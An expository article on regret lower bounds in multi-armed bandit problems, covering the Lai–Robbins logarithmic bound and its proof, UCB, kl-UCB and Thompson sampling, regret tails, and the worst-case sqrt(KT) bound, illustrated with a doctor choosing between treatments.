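# Regret lower bounds and the unavoidable cost of exploration

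## Exploration, exploitation and regret

In statistics and machine learning, *regret* is the expected reward that an agent loses because it did not know from the start how its environment responds to its actions. On each move, the agent can explore by trying an action to find out what it brings, or exploit by repeating the action with the best record so far. It loses reward when it explores a poor action, or when it fails to explore and misses a better one. A *lower bound* on regret is a proof that every algorithm in a stated class must lose at least a given amount.

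The simplest setting for such proofs is the *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler deciding which machine in a row to play next. Each action is called an *arm*, and K is the number of arms.

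The problem came from medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, argued that nobody could object to using even meagre data as a guide when one has to act before more can be collected. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, introduce bandits through the same situation, in which a doctor has several treatments for one illness, does not know how well they work, and sees the result of each patient's treatment before treating the next.

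Suppose a doctor has two treatments. A cures 50% of patients and B cures 60%, but she knows neither figure. The problem is hard because giving a patient A tells her nothing about whether B would have worked. Suppose A has cured at least one patient and B fails its first three, as it will about one time in sixteen. If she always follows the better record, she will now give A forever, because B's average is zero and A's can never fall that low. Treating more patients will improve her estimate of A but won't correct her underestimate of B.

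### Measuring the loss

Write $\mu_a$ for the average reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm. The *gap* of a worse arm is the difference, $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$. The *horizon* T is the total number of rounds over which one judges the agent, and the *oracle* is an imagined agent that knows the averages from the start and pulls the best arm every time. Regret is the oracle's expected total minus the agent's:

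$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\Big] = \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$$

Here $X_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the agent pulls arm $a$. The second equality holds because each pull of arm $a$ loses $\Delta_a$ on average relative to the best arm. To bound regret, it is enough to bound how often the agent pulls each worse arm. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the regret defined here "pseudo-regret". It uses "regret" for a comparison with the arm that gave the highest total reward on the actual draws, where chance alone can contribute an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$.

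With 1,000 patients, the oracle cures 600 on average. A doctor who gives A to an average of 80 patients loses an expected 80 × 0.1 = 8 cures. If there is a third treatment, C, that cures only 30%, giving it to 20 patients loses another 20 × 0.3 = 6. Using a very bad arm rarely can therefore add nearly as much regret as using a slightly bad one often.

How much should she explore? Go back to two treatments, and let her run a trial with equal numbers on A and B, then give everyone else whichever did better. A normal approximation to the cure counts gives these figures:

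| Trial patients per treatment | Chance of choosing A | Cures lost in the trial | Expected cures lost afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 2.5 | 22.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 8% | 10 | 6.1 | 16 |
| 200 | 2% | 20 | 1.3 | 21 |

A long trial identifies the better treatment more reliably than a short one, which is often wrong, but it gives the worse treatment to more patients. The best length depends on the gap in effectiveness between the treatments, which the doctor does not know.

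The modern statement of the problem goes back to *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952), in which a player chooses between two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. Robbins stressed that the whole problem is deciding which coin to toss next, with no final verdict to reach about the coins. He examined a rule that keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run it loses at most about 17 cents a toss, while picking one coin at random and sticking to it can lose as much as 50 cents. On treatments A and B the same rule would lose about 44 cures per thousand patients, hardly better than the 50 lost by strict alternation, and the rate never improves. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. It tosses each coin at certain fixed times, which become ever rarer, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average.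 Regret can therefore grow more slowly than T, and lower bounds limit how slowly it can grow.

### How fast evidence accumulates

The gap determines what a pull of the wrong arm costs. How many such pulls the agent needs depends on something else, namely how quickly an arm's results reveal what kind of arm it is. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures this. For results that really come from distribution P, it is the average amount by which one result raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of P over a rival distribution Q:

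$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right]$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities (or densities) that P and Q give to the result. For a reward that is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, known as a Bernoulli reward, with true probability $p$ and rival probability $q$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\ln(p/q) + (1-p)\,\ln\big[(1-p)/(1-q)\big]$$

The doctor wants to know whether A, which really cures 50% of patients, might cure 60%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Evidence at 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so she needs about 147 patients on A on average. If the alternative were 90%, the divergence would be about 0.51 nats and she would need about six. For small gaps, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap,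 so halving the gap about quadruples the number of patients. Swapping the two distributions also changes the divergence slightly, since kl(0.6, 0.5) is about 0.0201 nats.

### Three yardsticks

Suppose a doctor gives B to everyone and ignores the results. Her regret on the problem above is zero. If the cure rates were reversed, with A at 60% and B at 50%, she would lose 100 cures in 1,000 patients. Averaged over the two possibilities with equal weight, her loss is 50. The regret of the same rule therefore depends on whether we measure it on one particular problem, in the worst case, or on average.

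A rule that always picks the same option has zero regret on any problem where that option happens to be best, so the lowest possible regret on a single problem is not a useful benchmark. Theorists therefore consider only *consistent policies*, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class considered. This excludes the doctor who always gives B. The regret of a consistent policy must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T.

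*Worst-case* (or *minimax*) *regret* is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. Robbins defined this quantity for his two coins but did not determine its value. For $K$ arms it grows like $\sqrt{KT}$. This is consistent with logarithmic regret on a fixed problem, because the hardest problem changes with the horizon $T$.

*Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over environments drawn from a *prior*, the probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it acts. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so an algorithm's Bayesian regret is never higher than its regret in its worst environment. Theorists can therefore prove a worst-case lower bound by finding one prior under which every algorithm has high average regret, since each algorithm must have at least that much regret in some environment. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning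 with Regret Bounds* (2018) cites a theorem of this kind for bandits. A *Bayes-optimal agent* achieves the lowest possible Bayesian regret because its policy maximises expected total reward under its prior, taking into account the value of what it will learn. Kaufmann and Garivier note that this policy can in principle be computed exactly, but that the computation is usually infeasible.

### Two algorithms that explore well

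*Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms* act as if each arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi sets out in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of slides, the agent pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward of arm } a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $t$ is the current round and $N_a$ the number of pulls of arm $a$ so far. Say that after 200 patients A has cured 20 of 40 and B has cured 96 of 160. A's index is 0.50 + 0.51 = 1.01 and B's is 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86, so the next patient gets A, the treatment with the worse record and the larger uncertainty. Each further patient on A shrinks its bonus, and A drops out of favour until the slow growth of $\ln t$ brings it back. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that this keeps regret low by observing that the agent pulls a worse arm only if the best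 arm's index has fallen below its true average, or the worse arm's results have been misleadingly good, or the agent has pulled the worse arm fewer than about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. The first two are rare enough to add only a constant. With two arms the regret is then at most about $8\ln T/\Delta + 2$.

That guarantee is loose at short horizons. For a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 patients, it limits the loss to about 555 cures, but the most the doctor could lose is 100. At a million patients the limit is about 1,100, while always giving A would lose 100,000. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that simple rules achieve logarithmic regret at every horizon, for any rewards in a bounded range. Later variants replace the square-root bonus with one built on the KL divergence. The best known, kl-UCB, matches the logarithmic lower bound,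 including its constant, for Bernoulli rewards.

*Thompson sampling* explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The agent starts with a prior over each arm's average reward and updates it after every result. In each round it draws a random value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest value. It therefore pulls each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is the best one under those beliefs. With the record above and a prior that treats all cure rates as equally likely, the next patient gets A with a probability of about 12%, whereas under the UCB rule A was certain. As results come in, the beliefs narrow and the draws for A rarely exceed those for B.

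In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), Thompson describes testing the idea by hand. He shuffled bright and dulled ball bearings in a triangular cardboard box and used the order in which they lined up to choose the treatment with the right probability. In two runs of 100 simulated patients, with one treatment that cured a quarter of patients and another that cured half, the worse treatment went to 23 patients in the first run and 14 in the second. The first proof that the method's regret grows only logarithmically came much later, in Agrawal and Goyal's *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011). Both algorithms also come within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case rate, according to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses them as baselines. They thus provide the matching upper bounds, which show that the lower bounds are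 close to what an agent can achieve.

### Finding the best arm is a different task

A company that tests two versions of a website may not mind losing sales during the test, so long as the test is short and picks the right version. The relevant measure is then the number of samples needed to identify the best arm with a given confidence. In the table above, the trial with 200 patients per treatment is better for this purpose because its chance of error is 2%, though it loses more cures than the trial with 100.

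Minimising regret and identifying the best arm call for different behaviour throughout. Kaufmann and Garivier point out that a good regret minimiser gives each worse arm a vanishing share of the pulls, while the most efficient way to identify the best arm keeps every arm at a fixed share. An agent with low regret therefore stays somewhat unsure for a long time whether the arm it pulls most is the best. They also report that, for two arms with normally distributed rewards, the best strategy that tests first and commits afterwards has at least twice the regret of kl-UCB. Clinical trials can fall between the two aims. In *Reducing the Number of Inferior Treatments in Clinical Trials*, Flehinger, Louis and colleagues (1972) wanted to reach a reliable verdict with the fewest patients on the inferior treatment, whatever the total number of patients.

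### Adding states

In a bandit problem, the doctor's choice for one patient does not affect the next patient's prospects. But if she treats the same patient every week, each treatment changes the patient's condition the following week. The standard model for such cases is the *Markov decision process (MDP)*, an environment with states in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a next state with fixed probabilities; a bandit is an MDP with a single state.

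States make exploration harder in two ways. An action with a poor immediate reward may lead somewhere good, so the agent has to learn both what rewards actions give and where they lead. With ten conditions and two treatments, it has to learn 20 average rewards and 180 independent transition probabilities. The agent also has to reach a state before it can learn anything there, which may take a long run of correct choices. Many results assume that the environment returns to its start after a fixed number of steps, the *episode length* H, which gives the agent repeated attempts.

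The oracle in an MDP knows all the rewards and transition probabilities and follows the best policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) defines regret for an environment without resets as the sum, over all steps, of the difference between what the best policy would earn from the current state and what the agent's present policy would earn from there. This definition counts the loss from a bad move when the agent makes it, and measures later losses from the state the agent has reached. Other definitions compare the agent with an oracle that never made the bad move, and the resulting regret can be vastly different if the move can't be undone.

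### What a lower bound asserts

A lower bound on regret applies to every algorithm, whereas an upper bound applies to only one. An algorithm here is any rule, deterministic or randomized, that chooses the next action from the record of past actions and rewards. Because this definition doesn't limit memory or running time, a lower bound also covers rules that no computer could execute, including the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior.

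Such theorems are possible because the doctor lacks information that no analysis of her existing records can supply. Suppose that in a second hospital B again cures 60% of patients, but A cures 70%. Results from B look the same in both hospitals, so she can tell which one she is in only by giving patients A. If she does this too rarely to find out, and she is in the second hospital, she loses on average about one cure for every ten patients. But giving A often enough to find out means fewer cures if she is in the first hospital, where A is the worse treatment.

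Lower bounds differ in what they guarantee. A worst-case bound guarantees that every algorithm does badly on at least one problem in the class, though that problem may differ between algorithms. The logarithmic bound holds on every problem with a worse arm (provided no arm already yields the maximum possible reward), but only for consistent policies. Neither bound applies when its assumptions fail. For example, a doctor who has read a reliable trial of A and B, or who sees another hospital's results as well as her own, has information that the theorem assumes she lacks.

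## Why regret must grow at least logarithmically

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the least that a consistent policy can spend on each worse arm. They took rewards from a known family of distributions with one unknown parameter, such as treatments that each cure an unknown share of patients. Write $\nu_a$ for the reward distribution of arm $a$ and $\nu^*$ for that of the best arm. Under any consistent policy, each worse arm satisfies

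$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}$$

For large $T$, then, the policy pulls arm $a$ at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)$ times on average. Each of those pulls loses $\Delta_a$, so

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}$$

In the doctor's example, treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 50%. The divergence is 0.0204, so the doctor gives A to at least about 49 ln T patients, and the regret is at least about 4.9 ln T. At a horizon of one million patients, ln T is 13.8, and these bounds come to 677 patients on A and 68 lost cures. The table repeats the calculation for other alternatives to B.

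| Cure rate of the worse treatment | Divergence from 60% | Patients on it | Regret | Regret by the formula at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0051 | 194 ln T | 9.7 ln T | 134 |
| 50% | 0.0204 | 49 ln T | 4.9 ln T | 68 |
| 30% | 0.1838 | 5.4 ln T | 1.6 ln T | 23 |

The treatment closest to the best one adds the most regret, because as the gap between them shrinks, the number of patients the doctor needs to rule out the worse one grows faster than the loss per patient falls.

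Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, give a short argument for the logarithmic rate. In a trial like the doctor's, with $s$ pulls of each arm, regret grows in proportion to $s$, while the chance of then choosing the wrong arm shrinks exponentially in $s$. A wrong choice adds regret proportional to $T$, so $s$ must grow like $\ln T$ to keep the expected regret from a wrong choice small. This explains the rate for agents that test first and then commit. Lai and Robbins's theorem also covers agents that switch freely between arms.

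### The proof

Suppose the doctor uses a policy that gives A to half as many patients as the theorem requires, about 24.5 ln T. In the second hospital from earlier, B still cures 60% of patients, but A now cures slightly more, by a margin ε. Any record she could see in the first hospital could also occur in the second, but with a different probability. Each patient given A lowers the logarithm of the record's probability in the second hospital, relative to the first, by about 0.0204 on average. After 24.5 ln T such patients, the logarithm has fallen by about half of ln T, so a typical record from the first hospital is about $\sqrt{T}$ times less likely in the second. When T is one million, that is a factor of about 1,000.

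Because her policy depends only on the record, there is a probability of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ that in the second hospital she sees what she would have seen in the first and gives B to nearly everyone. That loses about $\varepsilon T$ cures, so her expected regret in the second hospital is at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. This grows as a power of $T$, so the policy isn't consistent. If she gave A to 90% of the required number of patients, the same reasoning would give a regret of about $\varepsilon T^{0.1}$, which still grows as a power of $T$.

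Kaufmann and Garivier turn this argument into a short proof. It rests on an inequality that compares two worlds which differ only in arm $a$, with distribution $\nu_a$ in world 1 and $\nu_a'$ in world 2. For any event $E$ that the first $T$ rounds decide,

$$\mathbb{E}_1[N_a(T)]\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu_a')\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{P}_1(E),\mathbb{P}_2(E)\big)$$

The left side is the average evidence for world 1 in the full record. Only arm $a$ contributes to it, since the other arms behave identically in both worlds. The right side is the evidence an observer gets from learning only whether $E$ happened, which can't exceed the evidence in the full record. The proof then has four steps.

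1. Choose $\nu_a'$ so that arm $a$ has average reward $\mu^*+\varepsilon$ and is the best arm in world 2. Let $E$ be the event that the policy pulls arm $a$ fewer than $T/2$ times.
2. In world 1, arm $a$ is a worse arm, and a consistent policy pulls it only a vanishing share of the time. So $\mathbb{P}_1(E)$ tends to 1.
3. In world 2, if $E$ happens, at least $T/2$ pulls go to arms that are worse by at least $\varepsilon$. The regret there is therefore at least $\mathbb{P}_2(E)\,\varepsilon T/2$. Consistency keeps this regret below $T^{\alpha}$ for any $\alpha>0$ once $T$ is large, so $\mathbb{P}_2(E)$ is at most $2T^{\alpha-1}/\varepsilon$.
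4. When the first probability is near 1 and the second is tiny, the right-hand side of the inequality is close to $\ln(1/\mathbb{P}_2(E))$, which is at least $(1-\alpha)\ln T$ minus a constant. Dividing by the divergence gives the number of pulls, and letting $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the theorem.

### Why 68 is not a guarantee at one million

Consistency restricts a policy only as $T$ goes to infinity. A doctor could give B to her first million patients and only then start exploring sensibly. Her policy is consistent, and at $T$ = 1,000,000 its regret on this problem is zero.

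The formula can give a regret larger than the largest possible loss. If A cured 59.9% of patients, the formula would give a regret of about 6,600 at a million patients, but giving A to all of them would lose only 1,000 cures.

Sensible policies can also have less regret than the formula gives. For 1,000 patients, the formula gives 34 lost cures, while the simple trial described earlier, with 100 patients per treatment, loses about 16. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove an upper bound for a tuned UCB rule with normally distributed rewards. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a million rounds, their bound is about 56, while the Lai–Robbins formula gives 69. The two results are consistent because their bound combines the ln T term with a negative term in ln ln T, which becomes negligible only at enormous horizons.

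Kaufmann and Garivier use the phrase "wrong folk theorem" for the belief that no strategy can ever have lower regret than the formula gives. In their reading, the proof is informative only when $T$ is so large that any reasonable policy has already identified the best arm with high probability. They also report a result that regret at first grows in proportion to $T$. With many arms, this may be the only phase anyone observes.

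The inequality in the proof also gives guarantees at a fixed horizon if we replace consistency with an explicit limit on regret. Suppose the doctor wants a regret of at most 500 over a million patients, whether A cures 50% or 62%. Then the probability that A gets at least half the patients is at most 1% if it cures 50%, and the probability that it gets fewer than half is at most 5% if it cures 62%. With these numbers, the inequality shows that when A cures 50%, she must give it to at least 98 patients on average and lose about 10 cures. This is much less than 68, but it holds for every policy that meets her limit at that horizon.

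### Weakening the consistency assumption

The theorem needs some assumption that excludes the doctor who always gives B. Salomon and colleagues examined how much of the bound still holds under a weaker assumption than consistency. They call a policy *α-consistent* if its regret on every problem grows more slowly than $T^a$ for every $a$ above α, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The proof is the same, except that the exponent no longer shrinks to zero in the last step, so the minimum number of pulls becomes $(1-\alpha)\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$. A doctor who accepts regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on some problems can therefore halve the minimum on the others.

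Variants of the UCB rule form one family of such policies. Salomon and colleagues replaced the 2 in its bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/N_a}$, with a smaller number ρ. When ρ is below one half, the rule explores too little, and on some problems its regret grows roughly as $T^{1-2\rho}$. On easy problems, where each arm gives the same reward every time, the regret is only about $\rho\ln T/\Delta$.

Salomon and colleagues prove that, for ρ below 0.4, no policy can detect an easy problem and explore less only there. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives 0.75. A consistent policy has to pull the first arm at least about 0.72 ln T times, because an arm that has given only 0 so far might still give 1 on most later pulls. The low-exploration rule pulls it at most about 0.71 ln T times. A policy that matched the low-exploration rule here would therefore be inconsistent, and it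 would do worse than a consistent policy on some other problem.

No general logarithmic lower bound holds if the only requirement is that average regret per round tends to zero on every problem. A UCB rule with a suitable multiple of $\ln\ln t$ in place of $2\ln t$ meets this requirement. When each arm always gives the same reward, this rule pulls the worse of two arms only on the order of $\ln\ln T/\Delta^2$ times.

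Still, Salomon and colleagues show, without assuming consistency, that every policy has regret of at least order ln T in some environment. Their proof compares two environments that share an arm, which is best in the first but not in the second. If the policy's regret in the first grows more slowly than ln T, it tries the other arms so rarely that its regret in the second grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

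Consistency is therefore a reasonable demand on an agent that can't rule out any environment in the class, but too strong for one that can. If the doctor knew that A cannot cure more than 60% of patients, that would rule out the second hospital, and always giving B would be right.

### Other kinds of reward

Burnetas and Katehakis made the role of such knowledge explicit in 1996, when they extended the theorem to much more general distributions. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of reward distributions that the agent considers possible for an arm. In place of the divergence from the best arm, their bound uses the divergence from the nearest distribution in $\mathcal{M}$ that would make arm $a$ the best:

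$$\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'):\ \nu'\in\mathcal{M},\ \mathrm{mean}(\nu')>\mu^*\}$$

A consistent policy pulls each worse arm $a$ at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)$ times, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)$ is the infimum of $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu')$ over distributions $\nu'$ in $\mathcal{M}$ with mean above $\mu^*$. A larger $\mathcal{M}$ can contain such distributions closer to $\nu_a$, which increases the exploration the agent needs. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains no distribution that would make the arm best, the infimum is infinite and the lower bound is zero. This happens, for example, when the best arm always gives the maximum possible reward.

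When rewards are normally distributed, regret must grow faster if their standard deviation σ is unknown. With σ known, the regret from one worse arm is at least about $(2\sigma^2/\Delta)\ln T$, where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. With σ unknown, *Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (Cowan and Katehakis, 2018) gives the constant multiplying $\ln T$ as $2\Delta/\ln(1+\Delta^2/\sigma^2)$. For σ = 0.5, the two constants are almost equal at a gap of 0.1 (5.0 and 5.1), but at a gap of 1 they are 0.5 and 1.24. The constant is larger when σ is unknown because low results from the worse arm could also come from an arm with a high average and widely scattered rewards.

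At the other extreme, the agent may know too little for logarithmic regret to be possible. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, note that without restrictions on $\mathcal{M}$ the infimum is zero. This is because adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward of a trillion to any arm raises its average by about 1,000, but the results will look the same for hundreds of millions of pulls. Some limit on extreme rewards is necessary, such as a bounded range or a known bound on a suitable moment.

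The theorem also assumes that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Graves and Lai later found smaller bounds for related arms.

### Algorithms that attain the constant

Lai and Robbins also showed that a policy can attain their bound. Their rule goes through the arms in turn and compares each arm's upper confidence bound with the current leader's average reward. In 1987 Lai replaced it with a simpler rule that gives each arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest index. According to Ren and Zhang, this simpler rule attains the Lai–Robbins bound and, under mild conditions on the prior, also approximates the Bayes-optimal policy for long horizons.

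The kl-UCB algorithm works in the same way, and its index shows why the bound is attainable. The index of arm $a$ in round $t$ is the highest average $q$ that satisfies

$$N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le \ln t$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average so far. (The theoretical analysis adds a small term in ln ln t on the right.) Once $N_a$ exceeds $\ln t/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$, the results usually put $\mu^*$ out of reach for the worse arm and the agent stops pulling it. This is the number of pulls in the lower bound.

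On the doctor's earlier record of 200 patients, A's index is 0.74 and B's is 0.72. The square-root rule gave A an index of 1.01, which is higher than any possible cure rate. When averages are near one half, a well-tuned square-root bonus adds almost no regret. For arms at 0.6 and 0.5, the constant multiplying ln T is 5.0, compared with 4.9 in the lower bound. The difference matters when success is rare. If 2% of visitors buy with one website design and 1% with another, the lower bound is about 3.2 ln T, while the guarantee for the square-root rule is 50 ln T.

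Thompson sampling also attains the constant, for suitable priors and one-parameter families such as Bernoulli rewards. For rewards with any distribution on a bounded range, Honda and Takemura developed algorithms that attain the more general constant of Burnetas and Katehakis. The best known is IMED, which favours arms that the agent has rarely pulled or whose results give little evidence that another arm is better.

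An agent can come close to the Lai–Robbins constant without assuming that each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution. The Tsallis-INF algorithm (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) has regret within a factor of two of the Lai–Robbins bound when the distributions are fixed, and regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ when an adversary chooses the rewards.

### What the average hides

The theorem bounds the average over all possible runs, and a single run may look quite different. Cowan and Katehakis study a policy that pulls any arm it has tried fewer than $g(t)$ times and otherwise pulls the arm with the best record, where $g$ can grow as slowly as one likes. With probability one, the loss on a single run (measured by the gaps of the arms pulled) eventually grows only as fast as $g(T)$, which may be much slower than ln T. The average loss doesn't grow this slowly, because on a few runs the best arm has a misleading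 start and the policy takes extremely long to return to it. Cowan and Katehakis do not recommend such policies, since the slow growth appears only at impractically long horizons.

Policies that attain the Lai–Robbins constant have a similar weakness. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that for normal rewards, and for most other continuous ones, the probability that such a policy's regret exceeds $x$ is about $1/x$. The result holds for $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$, and it establishes the exponent but not the constant factors. If the probability fell as a smaller power of $1/x$ over this range, expected regret would grow faster than logarithmically.

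The proof again changes one arm, but this time it makes the best arm look bad. To mistake the worse arm for the best one over most of the horizon, the agent would need to see misleadingly high results on a number of pulls proportional to $T$, which is exponentially unlikely. To dismiss the best arm, it needs to see misleadingly low results on only about $\ln T$ pulls, because it then rarely tries that arm again. The probability of this is exponentially small in $\ln T$, so it is a negative power of $T$.

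Suppose the doctor uses kl-UCB and B fails on its first $k$ patients. B's index at patient $t$ is then $1-t^{-1/k}$, which stays below 0.5 until patient $2^k$, so nearly everyone until then gets A. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in 9,500 and send roughly the first 1,000 patients to A. Twenty have a probability of about one in 91 million and send roughly the first million to A. Each further failure multiplies the probability by 0.4 and doubles the number of patients, so the probability that more than $x$ patients get A falls as $x^{-1.32}$. Fan and Glynn's exact result for kl-UCB gives the same exponent. The tail is lighter than $1/x$ because B's worst possible result, a failure, has a positive probability that differs between the arms. As the gap between the arms shrinks, the exponent approaches −1 here as well.

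When the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls like $1/x$, the standard deviation of regret grows roughly as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ or faster, even though average regret grows like $\ln T$. Average regret is also sensitive to errors in the model. Fan and Glynn show that if a kl-UCB rule is designed for normal rewards with a certain variance and the true variance is twice as large, its expected regret grows faster than any power of $T$ below one half for every pair of arms with different average rewards. A doctor who relies on the logarithmic guarantee therefore needs the right noise model.

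More exploration makes very large losses rarer but raises expected regret. Fan and Glynn prove that if the probability of a policy's regret reaching a fixed fraction of $T$ is to fall as $T^{-(1+b)}$ on every problem, its expected regret must be at least $1+b$ times the Lai–Robbins bound. Increasing the exploration term of a UCB rule by that factor achieves the lighter tail. For the doctor, $b=1$ would double the bound from $4.9 \ln T$ to $9.8 \ln T$. With $b=0$, the same reasoning gives a new proof of the Lai–Robbins theorem, because a policy that explored less than the bound requires would have a tail so heavy in some environment that its average regret there would grow as a power of $T$.

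Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis of regret tails from one-parameter families to rewards with a bounded range or a bounded moment. When rewards can take only finitely many values, their upper bound on the regret tail of a generalized kl-UCB rule matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly.

An agent can avoid both the logarithmic growth and the heavy tail if it doesn't need to find the best arm. *Satisficing regret* counts only the shortfall below a target the agent considers good enough. If at least one arm meets the target, the SELECT-LITE algorithm from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) keeps expected satisficing regret below a constant that does not depend on the horizon, and large losses become exponentially rare. A doctor content with any treatment that cures at least 55% of patients could use SELECT-LITE to choose between A and B, and her expected shortfall would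 stay bounded however many patients she treated.

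## Worst-case regret in bandits and Markov decision processes

When the gap between two arms is small, the Lai–Robbins formula exceeds the most that an agent can lose. The table compares the two amounts for one million patients when treatment B has a 60% cure rate.

| Cure rate of A | Regret by the formula | Regret if every patient gets A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 100,000 |
| 59% | 665 | 10,000 |
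| 59.9% | 6,600 | 1,000 |
| 59.99% | 66,000 | 100 |

A sensible policy's regret is roughly the smaller of the two amounts, so the doctor's regret is highest at an intermediate gap. If the gap is large, she soon finds the better treatment, and if it is tiny, her mistakes lose few cures. The two amounts are equal at a gap of about 0.26 percentage points, where each is about 2,600 cures.

This rough figure is somewhat too high, because the factor ln T is unnecessary at the hardest gap. Settling permanently on the wrong arm there adds about as much regret as testing does, so a fixed level of confidence is enough. Detecting a gap of Δ then takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of an arm. If K arms share T pulls equally, each gets $T/K$, so the agent can barely detect a gap of $\sqrt{K/T}$. Losing that much on most rounds gives a total regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$. The hardest gap shrinks as T grows, which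 is why worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ although regret on each fixed problem grows only like ln T.

### One better arm among K

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved the lower bound in 2002. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, for every algorithm there is a set of K arms with rewards of 0 or 1 on which its regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$$

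With ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 158.

The proof compares K + 1 worlds. In world 0, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. In world $i$, arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 with the slightly higher probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, and the other arms are the same as in world 0. The agent is not told which world it is in.

In world 0 the agent has T pulls to divide among K identical arms, so the average arm gets $T/K$. World $i$ looks different only when the agent pulls arm $i$, and each such pull gives about $2\varepsilon^2$ nats of evidence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two worlds by at most the square root of half the total evidence. The same limit applies to the share of pulls that arm $i$ gets, so this share is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_0[N_i(T)]}$ higher in world $i$ than in world 0. Averaged over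 worlds 1 to K, the better arm gets at most a share $1/K+\varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$ of the pulls. Every other pull loses ε, so the average regret is at least about

$$\varepsilon T\left(1-\frac{1}{K}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right)$$

A larger ε increases the regret from each wrong pull but also makes the better arm easier to find. The expression is highest when ε is $\tfrac12(1-1/K)\sqrt{K/T}$, where it equals $\tfrac14(1-1/K)^2\sqrt{KT}$. At least one of the worlds must have regret at least as high as the average. With two arms the constant is 1/16. The theorem's smaller constant, 1/20, also covers short horizons, where the approximation for the evidence is less accurate.

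For ten treatments and a million patients, the hardest advantage is 0.14 percentage points and the bound is about 640 cures. If the doctor gave each treatment to 100,000 patients, the standard error of each cure rate would be 0.16 points, so she could easily miss the best treatment. Equal division loses about 1,280 cures, and the proof shows that no policy can cut this loss by more than half in all ten worlds.

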